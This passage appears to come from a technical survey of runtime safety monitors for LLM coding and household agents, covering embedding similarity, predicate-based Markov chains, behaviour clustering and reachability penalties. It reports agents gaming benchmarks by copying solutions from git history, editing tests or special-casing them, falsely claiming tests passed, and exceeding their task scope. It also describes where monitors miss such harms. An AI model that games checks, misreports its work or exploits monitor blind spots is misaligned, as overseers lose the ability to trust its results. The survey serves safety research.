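Code shows the same pattern. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) compared successive versions of functions during code review and found an average similarity of about 0.99, even when the text had changed. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) compared correct programs with copies that contained a deliberate bug. In 66.8% of 938 cases, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 placed at least one buggy copy closer to the task description than the correct program. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the figure was 78.4%. The typical gap was 0.002. These results suggest that the embeddings contained little information about whether the code worked. They don't show that the embeddings favored buggy code, because an embedding that ignored correctness would still place at least one of two buggy copies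 closer than the correct program two-thirds of the time.

*CogTax* (2026), which classifies shell commands for teaching, treats it as an advantage that commands with different paths or reordered flags get similar embeddings. One of its methods replaces every path with the same placeholder before embedding the command. This makes sense for teaching, where deleting one folder is much like deleting another, but in a safety monitor it would give the same embedding to a command that deletes a build folder and one that deletes the whole file system.

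The information isn't always missing, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed images and text together, and found that adding "not" moved the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. For embeddings of length 1, this leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95, so negation can be clearly present in an embedding and still hardly affect the similarity. Frias also found that, after controlling for how many words the texts shared, the two best of nine models scored a faithful paraphrase higher than a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. That study was small, with ten pairs of texts for each condition.

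Using that information in practice is harder. When Frias reran the failed check with the model that had done best in the controlled test, it still performed no better than chance, because ordinary texts don't control for wording. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, which helped considerably, but recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on examples written by a language model. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trains an embedding to ignore style and respond to facts, and reports that shared names can still outweigh an error in how the named things are related. That is worrying for an agent told to delete one branch and keep another, since swapping the two names reverses the instruction but leaves all the words the same. Training for greater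 sensitivity may also make retrieval generalize less well, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states.

### Two delete commands

Suppose a coding agent is working in a repository where one branch holds the only copy of a colleague's work. The command `git branch -d rounding-old` is fairly safe, because git refuses to delete a branch whose work it hasn't found elsewhere. With a capital letter, `git branch -D rounding-old` deletes the branch regardless. `git branch --delete rounding-old` is the long form of the first command.

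None of the studies above measured these commands, so the similarities here are illustrative. Suppose the dangerous command has a similarity of 0.99 to the safe one, as with the edited kernel functions, and the long form has a similarity of 0.98 because it changes more characters. If the reference data contain only the safe command, repeated 99 times, the estimators return the following values.

| Estimator | `-d` (safe) | `-D` (dangerous) | `--delete` (safe) |
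|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' neighbour value, from 1 to 17 | 17 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Chance of sharing a SimHash cell with `-d`, 16 planes | 100% | 48% | 35% |
| Elliptical score, λ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.049 |

All three estimators score the harmless long form as more unusual than the dangerous command. With only one kind of reference text, each just rescales the cosine similarity, so a better estimator can't correct the order.

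The elliptical score has an advantage when the data are more varied. Suppose the base policy has also run an unrelated command 100 times with a short flag and 100 times with a long one, and the long form shifts both commands' embeddings in the same direction. The reference data then cover that direction. With λ = 0.01, the score of `--delete` falls from about 4 to 0.03, while `-D` stays at 2.0 if its own shift is perpendicular to the others. The neighbour value and the SimHash count hardly change, because the unrelated command is too far away. The elliptical score can therefore separate routine differences from unusual ones, if embeddings represent the routine ones as consistent directions. The result for "not" suggests that some embeddings do this for negation, but it came from image-text models and isn't evidence about flags.

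Even this advantage disappears if the base policy often uses `-D` on its own temporary branches. Its data then already covers the embedding direction for the capital letter, and the name "rounding-old" already appears in listings of the repository. Deleting the colleague's branch can therefore get a low score even though the base policy has never done it.

The amount of text in each embedding also matters. Suppose the monitor averages hidden states over a transcript of 1,000 tokens, as Tuyls and colleagues do for answers, and the command takes up the last ten. If each token's hidden state has length 1, changing the command can move the average by at most 0.02. When the average has a length close to 1, the similarity between the two transcripts stays above 0.999. Embedding the command on its own avoids this problem but leaves out the context that would show whose branch it is.

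## Describing states by safety predicates

An embedding model determines which differences between texts matter. A designer can instead write those differences down as predicates, which are yes-or-no questions such as "is the stove on?" Two situations are then the same state if all the answers match, however differently the texts describe them. This technique, called predicate abstraction, comes from program verification. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) applied it to logged runs of a system. With the single predicate "the value is above 1", a log of four values becomes a string such as 0, 0, 1, 1, and strings like this repeat often enough to be counted.

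### From questions to a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, August 2025, revised 2026) uses predicates to predict harm. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each state becomes a bit vector, a list of ones and zeros. The vector (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on and the agent left less than ten minutes ago, while (1, 0, 1) is the unsafe state.

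The designers then run the agent many times and count how often each state follows each other state. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1$$

where n_ij is the number of moves from i to j, n_i is the number of moves out of i, and k_i is the number of states that the experts allow to follow i. Adding α to every allowed move, known as Laplace smoothing, keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never came up in the recorded runs. Moves that the experts rule out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, stay at zero. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain. It has no separate actions, because it describes the agent and its surroundings together.

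While the agent works, a program called a model checker uses the chain to compute the probability that the run never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either halts the agent or adds an alert to its prompt. The alert lists the safety rule, the current state and the predicted move that triggered it, so the agent can change its plan, for instance by turning off the stove before leaving.

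### A small chain

Suppose the coding agent is in a risky state. At each step it has a 0.2 chance of causing harm, a 0.5 chance of returning to safety and a 0.3 chance of staying where it is. If h is the chance that it eventually causes harm, then

$$h=0.2+0.3\,h\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx 0.29$$

The probability of staying safe is about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.9 triggers the monitor, but a threshold of 0.7 doesn't.

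This calculation assumes that the danger is over once the agent returns to safety. If the agent then has a 0.1 chance of re-entering the risky state before its task ends, h rises to 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. If it worked forever and always eventually returned to the risky state, harm would be certain. A chain therefore needs either an end to the task or a limit on steps. *SafetyDrift* uses a step limit and a separate chain for each task category. In the small chain, the chance of harm is 0.20 within one step, 0.26 within two and 0.28 within three.

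Smoothing strongly affects states with few visits, in effect adding a novelty limit to the monitor. Suppose the agent has visited the risky state n times and returned to safety at once every time. With the same three possible moves, smoothing gives an estimated 1/(n+2) chance of eventual harm. A threshold of 0.9 on the chance of avoiding harm then triggers the monitor in any such state with fewer than eight visits, even though no harm has ever followed.

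### Results in a simulated household

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on an agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to carry out household tasks in a simulator. They learned each chain from 30 runs of the task. The last two columns of the table compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
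| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest halting setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but mostly by stopping nearly every run. Re-prompting was a much better tradeoff. It reduced the number of completed tasks by about as much as halting at 0.3 did, but prevented more than twice as many unsafe runs. Some of this benefit may come from the alert's reminder of the safety rule, rather than from the prediction that triggered it. Sending the same reminder at random steps would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include that comparison.

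The monitor also had the advantage that each chain came from 30 runs of the same task being monitored. A coding agent rarely gets the same request in the same repository twice, so its monitor would have to combine runs from different tasks.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing safety, citing the 65% reduction above. But they rated the certainty of the evidence "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims. In one study they describe, agents that use tools to carry out transactions kept finding other unsafe ways to proceed even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. In most settings, those agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation.

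### The driving tests

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo doesn't use a language model, so these tests show that the method works on another kind of system but provide little evidence about language agents.

On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, at 0.7, but it means little because the monitor also raised alarms on every safe drive at that threshold. At 0.3, the monitor warned before all seven violations, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The household agent still completed nearly half its tasks with re-prompting at 0.9, a stricter threshold than the one that flagged every safe drive, so a threshold that is useful in one domain may be useless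 in another.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The method comes with a formal guarantee. With enough data, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1−δ. The number of visits needed for each state i is

$$n_i\;\ge\;(1.1\,B)^2\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(\max_j\left|\frac12-\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\right|-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{2}\right]$$

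Here |S| is the number of states, and B measures how much small errors in single moves can grow in the final answer. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, four states and B = 1, the mildest case, a state that leads to two others equally often needs about 300 visits. The visit requirement applies to every state, including rare ones, and the states just before a harm are often rare. If a state comes up once in every hundred runs, 300 visits take about 30,000 runs.

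B is large when the agent tends to stay in one state for a long time. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 99.9% chance of staying put, a 0.02% chance of causing harm and a 0.08% chance of returning to safety. The eventual chance of harm is then 20%. If the chance of harm at each step is really 0.04%, the eventual chance is 33%, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in the first produces an error of 13 percentage points in the second. The driving chains were this persistent, and B was between ten million and a hundred million.

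For the household agent, the full guarantee with these values of ε and δ would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, whereas Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30. They say they were testing whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data, not certifying it. But 30 runs can easily miss rare harms, since a harm that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of them. In driving, a weaker guarantee without smoothing takes only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that moves missing from the data can't happen.

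More predicates worsen the shortage of visits per state, because each one doubles the number of possible states. Five predicates give at most 32 states. *AutoSpec* (2026), a method that learns safety rules for agents, uses libraries of 16 to 24 predicates, which would allow between 65,536 and 16.8 million states. Most combinations are impossible or never come up, but every useful predicate still divides the same visits among more states.

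The guarantee also does not cover a badly chosen set of predicates. Suppose a state records that the agent is about to delete a branch, but not whether a backup exists, and half of the repositories have one. With unlimited data, the chain predicts a 50% chance of lost work, which is correct on average, but the chance in any particular repository is either 0% or 100%.

### Does the current state contain enough history?

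A Markov chain predicts from the current state alone, so if a user told the agent forty steps ago to keep a branch, that instruction affects the prediction only if one of the predicates records it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such history can bias the estimated probabilities.

Recorded runs show how much history can matter. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, described an agent's state by its latest type of action, such as searching or editing, and measured how uncertain the next action was, in bits. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 2.85 bits using only the overall frequency of each action, 1.07 bits using the current state, and 0.69 bits using the last seven actions. The current state therefore held most of the useful information, but not all. But when the researchers predicted which runs would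 fail, accuracy fell slightly if they used two actions instead of one.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two checks before relying on such a chain. The memory check tests whether a model that uses the last two states fits the runs better, and the timing check compares predicted and recorded times to success. In 15 simulated datasets where the next state depended on the last two, the memory check rejected the chain every time, while the timing check found no problem. Both checks still need testing on real coding runs. Even the memory check could miss the effect of an instruction from forty steps earlier, because it includes only one extra past state.

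### Predicates for the coding agent

For the coding agent that might delete a colleague's branch, a designer could start with four predicates:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Can the agent delete branches on this server? | The server's permissions |
| Did the agent create this branch? | A log of the agent's commands |
| Does the branch's work exist anywhere else? | A search of other branches and backups |
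| Has the user allowed this deletion? | The conversation |

These questions give at most 16 states, few enough to count visits to each one. A program can ask the server the first three directly, so it can distinguish two repositories even when the agent has seen identical text in both, which no comparison of texts could do. The answers also stay the same whether the agent deletes the branch with a git command or through the hosting service.

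The fourth question is harder, because a program has to interpret what the user meant. *SafetyDrift* classifies 85% of steps with fixed rules and leaves the other 15% to a language model. If the model misreads the user's permission, the monitor looks up the wrong state, so even an accurate chain gives the wrong answer.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, allow for such mistakes by computing an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound holds however the errors are related. For example, if two detectors each miss 5% of forbidden deletions, 0.25% of deletions get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 5% do when they fail on the same cases. The designer still has to ask the right questions and know the error rates.

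A single destructive command may not require a chain. A simple rule could block the deletion whenever no other copy of the work exists and the user hasn't allowed it. Predicting harm is more useful when the danger builds over several steps, as with the unattended stove or an agent that reads confidential data and later writes a public message.

Harms that nobody lists are a harder problem. Deleting a branch can trigger an automated job that shuts down a preview website built from it. The agent might print a password in a public build log, or make the rounding test pass by accepting larger errors. A designer can add a predicate for each of these harms, but only after thinking of it. If no predicate concerns preview websites, the bit vector is the same whether the site stays up or goes down, and more data won't change that. An occupancy limit on these same 16 states would miss the shutdown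 too. Such a limit can catch an unforeseen trick, as the occupancy penalty did with the blocked on-ramps, only if the trick is visible in the states.

### Can software choose the predicates?

ProbGuard's method is much less useful without expert predicates. Cho and colleagues rebuilt it for coding and customer-service agents, using the latest action as the state and treating actions that were more common in failed runs as unsafe. They measured how often a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The average over five datasets was 64%, and the lowest result was 53%, even though they picked the best of 20 settings for each dataset. Their own method, which also uses details such as message lengths and error rates, averaged 82%. These tests measured task failure rather than harm, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

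*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP automatically as the agent works, but the developer has to define the states by hand. A model checker repeatedly uses the MDP to compute quantities such as the highest possible chance of success. In the paper's example, an agent that repairs programs moves between states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The work is a proof of concept and doesn't measure whether the system reduces harm.

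Its successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the predicates as well. It builds a decision tree from recorded runs, choosing at each branch the question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. This criterion is a poor guide to harm because an agent that never checks for backups behaves the same way with or without one, so the criterion gives no basis for separating the two cases. The model also assigns zero probability to any move that isn't in the recorded runs, and therefore to a harm that has never happened. The prototype can't yet learn predicates about the meaning of text. In a test with a simple file-handling agent, it detected unusual run lengths and mixes of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the mixes.

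*AutoSpec* learns from harm more directly. A person labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, without having to find the action that caused the problem, and the method looks for combinations of predicates that explain the labels. It can discover a rule nobody wrote, but only by combining predicates already in its library.

Language models can also write the state description themselves. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, have a model propose short programs that update the state after every step:

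$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1})$$

Here, s is the state, o is the latest observation, and a is the previous action. The agent sees only this state and its task instructions, not the full history. The search keeps programs that preserve the agent's success rate while shortening its input, then prompts the language model to modify and combine them. The best programs cut the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in the science simulator ScienceWorld, with no detectable loss of success. People can read each program to see exactly what it keeps.

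However, this search can discard information needed for safety. As with bisimulation, the state omits a backup that doesn't affect the reward, because omitting it makes the state shorter without lowering the success rate. A designer could instead reward programs for predicting harm, but would need labelled examples of that harm. Asking a language model to turn written safety rules into predicates would avoid the need for labelled examples, but the predicates would need careful checking. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

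## Comparing clusters of agent behaviour

Predicates miss any harm that nobody has thought of, but clustering doesn't require anyone to name the harm in advance. Software sorts recorded actions into behavioural clusters, which are groups of actions that do the same kind of thing, and a person decides whether any cluster looks harmful. The method still depends on that person recognising the harm.

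*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a harm that an automated judge missed. A coding agent ran `git log`, which lists a repository's past changes, to find the official solution to its task and copy it. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they had described the trick.

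The Hodoscope tool looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. A group might be all the runs of one model, or one model's runs on one set of tasks.

### From runs to a map of actions

Hodoscope splits each run into actions, each a single tool call with its result. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. For example, a command that prints 21 lines of a file in the web framework Django becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". The model is prompted to leave out file paths and library and function names, but to record whether the action failed. Without summaries, actions tend to cluster by project, so reading a Django file is grouped more closely with other Django work than with reading a file in another project.

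An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE then plots these lists as points on a flat map, with similar summaries close together. Summarising accounts for most of the cost. Processing one dataset of 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action.

For each group, Hodoscope places a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps to get a density f̂ at each point p of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

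$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Here g is the group under review and K is the number of groups. If one model has a density of 0.06 at a given point and two others have 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is 0.04. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue, and the reviewer can click any point to read the original action.

Hodoscope can also rank a group's actions for a reviewer who prefers a list. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

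$$\text{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 with the density difference, x is an action's position on the map, and S is the set of actions already on the list. The distance term stops one behaviour from filling the list. An action with weight 1 at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest listed action scores 0.2, so it ranks below one with weight 0.1 at a distance of 3, which scores 0.3.

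### Why it compares groups

Most rare actions are harmless, and misbehaviour can be common. In one of the tests below, 17.3% of a model's actions exploited a flaw in the benchmark. These actions were common for that model but unusual compared with other models' actions.

Hodoscope's comparison resembles an occupancy limit, with the other groups in place of the base policy, except that it subtracts densities instead of dividing them. Suppose reading files makes up 30% of a new model's actions and 24% of the other models' actions, while a destructive command makes up 1% of the new model's actions and 0.01% of the others'. The density ratios are 1.25 for reading files and 100 for the command, but the differences are 6 percentage points and about 1 percentage point. If the two clusters cover equal areas of the map, Hodoscope will rank reading files first. Subtraction avoids dividing by zero,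 but it gives more weight to differences in common actions than to drastic differences in rare ones.

### Findings on three benchmarks

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent has to rewrite a software library after most of its code has been removed. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a distinctive cluster of git commands. The benchmark had a previously unreported flaw: it left the library's git history in place, so the model could look up the original code and copy it.

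OpenHands, which had run the tests, removed the history and ran them again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. In *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, Neubig (2026) lists four other models that lost 12 to 13 percentage points each, and suggests that they had also used the history to some degree. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have solved three tasks instead of eight. The other four models would have solved two fewer each, a drop that could be partly due to chance. One of those four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, ran faster after the fix.

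The other two tests rediscovered known problems. The coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 had taken SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in an environment that exposed future fixes. Its `git log` commands formed a visible cluster, though they were only 79 of its 4,006 actions. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, the researchers compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on ordinary tasks. They found separate clusters for editing tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests. Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

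To measure the effort more systematically, they wrote a fixed rule for clear misbehaviour on each benchmark and recorded how far down the list the first matching action appeared. The table gives averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without group comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
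| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random ordering depend almost entirely on how common the misbehaviour is. If K of N actions match the rule, the first match in a random order is at position (N+1)/(K+1) on average. For SWE-bench, where the rule also counted `git show`, 132 of the 4,006 actions matched, so the expected position is about 30.

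These positions make discovery look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They come from the list for the group that misbehaved, but a reviewer of Commit0 who suspected no particular model would have had 15 lists to read. The reviewer could also read a matching action without recognising the problem, since a single `git log` can look as routine to a person as it did to Claude. The first 20 actions contained only 1.3 matches on average on SWE-bench and 1.2 on ImpossibleBench, so the list rarely shows a pattern. The map is better for showing patterns because the whole cluster is visible at once.

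### What each step contributes

Density weighting matters most. Without it, actions are chosen only for being far apart on the map, and on all three benchmarks the first match came later, on average, than in a random order.

The case for comparing groups is weaker than it appears from the full results. Weighting actions by their density within the group alone hardly changed performance on Commit0 or SWE-bench, probably because git commands have nearly identical summaries, which form a tight cluster even without a comparison. The comparison clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench, where the average position without it was 62, with a standard deviation of 72.

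Summaries helped most on SWE-bench, where removing them made the list no better than a random order. Dar (*Taxi*, 2026) found the same problem in 87,140 steps from four agents checking code for security flaws. Clustering the embeddings of the original text mostly grouped steps by the subject of the code, such as database queries or web forms. Dar instead used text patterns to group steps by what the agent was doing.

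HDBSCAN is a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark, which a real reviewer couldn't do, but the method still did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks and worse than random on SWE-bench. A poor fit doesn't distinguish an isolated oddity from a behaviour that the target group shows repeatedly.

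### Why the map is only a guide

The map's densities are not calibrated probabilities. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, but it changes distances and tends to even out dense and sparse regions. New runs generally require a new map, on which the old actions can land in different places. Stretching part of a map leaves density ratios unchanged but changes the size of density differences, though not their sign. A fixed threshold on the difference would therefore mean different things on different maps.

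The ranking also has no natural threshold for raising an alarm. Hodoscope scales the weights so that the largest positive difference always gets a weight of 1, so even two batches of runs from the same policy would produce a list with some action at the top. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide rather than a statistical test, and leave the reviewer to decide whether a distinctive behaviour is misbehaviour or just a different way of working. Hodoscope is therefore useful for deciding what to read, but not for setting an occupancy or novelty limit.

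### Misbehaviour that all groups share

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and its signal weakens when those groups misbehave at similar rates. If the other models had exploited Commit0's history in 15% of their actions, MiniMax-M2.5's 17.3% would have been only 2.3 percentage points higher. The LessWrong post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) reports that Claude Opus also copied code from the history.

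Other evidence suggests that different models often fail in the same way. The four agents in Dar's study judged the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws, and all four were wrong on 574 of them. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about 120. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one repository whose labels may be wrong, but without it the count was still 309 against an expected 65. Two different models working on the same warning also behaved more alike (average similarity 0.58) than one model working on two different warnings (0.29).

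When a flaw in the task causes the misbehaviour, comparing tasks may work better than comparing models. The ImpossibleBench test compared tasks, with GPT-5 in both groups. But harmless differences between tasks will also appear on the map. If every model misbehaves equally often on every task, neither comparison will reveal the misbehaviour.

Very rare misbehaviour is also hard to find, because it may not form a visible cluster. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch once in 4,006 actions, that action adds almost nothing to the density. A reviewer reading the actions in random order would need to read about 2,000 on average to find it.

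### Ordinary actions and lost details

Hodoscope's map doesn't show the order of actions, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading files and posting messages are both common, so neither would stand out on the map, even if a public message contained data from a confidential file. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* that agents can fail after a long series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

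One alternative uses language models to label passages of each run, then groups the labels across runs until few new categories appear. On three benchmarks, the categories covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had identified. Most of these were failures to complete tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find concealed harm.

Another option is to keep the clusters but record the order in which they occur. *Divergent Paths* (2026) groups the actions and observations for each task into states, so that every run becomes a path through a graph. *Programming by Chat* (2026) compares 4,864 real programming sessions by counting the changes needed to turn one session's sequence of user intentions into another's. The resulting groups were not sharply separated, perhaps because many sessions shared parts of their sequences.

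Summaries can also remove the detail that makes an action harmful. Hodoscope's prompt removes names, so deleting the agent's own temporary branch and deleting the only copy of a colleague's branch could both be summarised as "Deleted a branch" and "For cleaning up after a fix". As with other merged states, the density would not change if an agent shifted from the first action to the second. The original commands are still available, but nothing on the map would lead a reviewer to open them.

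The summary's line about motive creates another risk. According to the LessWrong post, language models used as monitors often accept an agent's justification for cheating. The model that writes the summaries could accept such justifications just as readily, and its account of the motive would then put a harmful action in a cluster with harmless ones.

### Clusters in real sessions

Companies have begun to cluster their agents' actual work. Dar, who works at a security company, describes five problems that users of the clustering tool Taxi found in production. In one, agents that were supposed to investigate only a specified target repeatedly went beyond it. Each run looked successful, but a cluster of out-of-scope steps revealed the pattern. Summaries that removed the target's name might have hidden this problem, so grouping by subject can also be useful for safety. The five reports are anecdotes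 and don't show how many problems the clusters missed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more data but gives less detail. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings within clusters of similar actions. The riskiest cluster they list, with an average of 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys, though they believe many such actions were tests. Averages can hide rare dangerous actions. For example, a cluster with 99 actions rated 1 and one rated 10 has an average of 1.09. Anthropic also excluded small clusters, analysed these calls in isolation, and could not inspect the underlying data because of its privacy rules.

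*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) used clusters of bad behaviour to build tests for other models. Language models searched 20,000 real sessions for undesirable behaviour and grouped similar findings. The researchers then picked recurring behaviours by hand, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them, and kept only those that a program could locate from recorded events. This again leaves out rare and subtle harms.

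Clusters can also supply examples for an automated judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's ImpossibleBench map to a judge's instructions. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, GPT-4.1 then caught 43.7% of cheating runs, up from 36.3%. The detection rate of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have focused it on those tricks at the expense of its broader judgement.

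## Reachability limits for language agents

A reachability constraint requires a test for failure if it is meant to make failure states unreachable, but not if it is meant to keep options open. The second kind is therefore attractive when nobody can list the possible harms.

### Counting the states an agent gives up

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state s after the agent's action with the state s₀ that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

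$$d(s;s_0)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s_0;x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the number of steps needed grows, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states, and the maximum ensures that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a repository has three branches, and states differ only in which of them exist, giving eight states. If the agent can delete branches but never restore them, it can reach all eight states at the start but only four after one deletion. If R is 1 for reachable states and 0 for the others, the penalty is 0.5. If the server keeps backups that the agent can restore, the penalty is 0.

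With 20 branches, the sum would have over a million terms. The sum also gives every state the same weight, so deleting the agent's own temporary branch gets the same penalty as deleting the colleague's, if neither has a backup.

The penalty becomes useless if the state is the whole transcript. Once the agent acts, it can never reach any transcript in which it did nothing at that step. Reading a file therefore makes just as many transcripts unreachable as deleting a branch does.

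### Replacing states with auxiliary goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the sum over states with a sum over a chosen set of auxiliary goals. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could still earn on that goal after taking action a in state s. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the agent's new reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

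where a₀ is the action of doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If there is one goal for reaching each state, and only losses count, the top of the fraction is relative reachability again, apart from the division by the number of states.

Suppose the coding agent has three auxiliary goals: merging the colleague's branch, passing the tests and freeing disk space. It could score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on them if it does nothing, and 0, 0.9 and 0.4 if it deletes the branch. With λ = 1, the penalty for deleting the branch is (0.8 + 0 + 0.1) / 2.0 = 0.45, which outweighs a reward of 0.1 for tidying up. But if the designer leaves out the first goal, the penalty falls to 0.1 / 1.2, or about 0.08, which is less than the reward, so the agent deletes the branch.

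The designer may not have to guess the right goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) found that even randomly generated goals made agents conservative in small grid worlds. However, a random goal in a grid world rewards particular squares, and a text agent has no equally natural set of states to reward at random.

AUP also penalises gains in ability. An agent that finds an administrator's password can do better on many goals, which raises its penalty even if it has destroyed nothing. Relative reachability does not penalise such a gain because no state has become harder to reach.

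### Tests on language agents

Nobody seems to have tested relative reachability itself on a language agent. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have considered the reversibility of these agents' actions mostly when evaluating them. A simpler approach is to label actions by whether anyone can undo them, as the reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) do. But a fixed label for deleting a branch would be wrong for some servers, because only some keep backups.

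One evaluation shows why such a penalty might help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and the easiest push traps the box in a corner. The agent sees only its reward, but a hidden score also subtracts points for a trapped box. The reward exceeded the hidden score by 6.4 to 9.5 points on average, depending on the model. The original puzzle subtracts at most 10 points for a trapped box, so every model must have trapped it in at least 64% of episodes.

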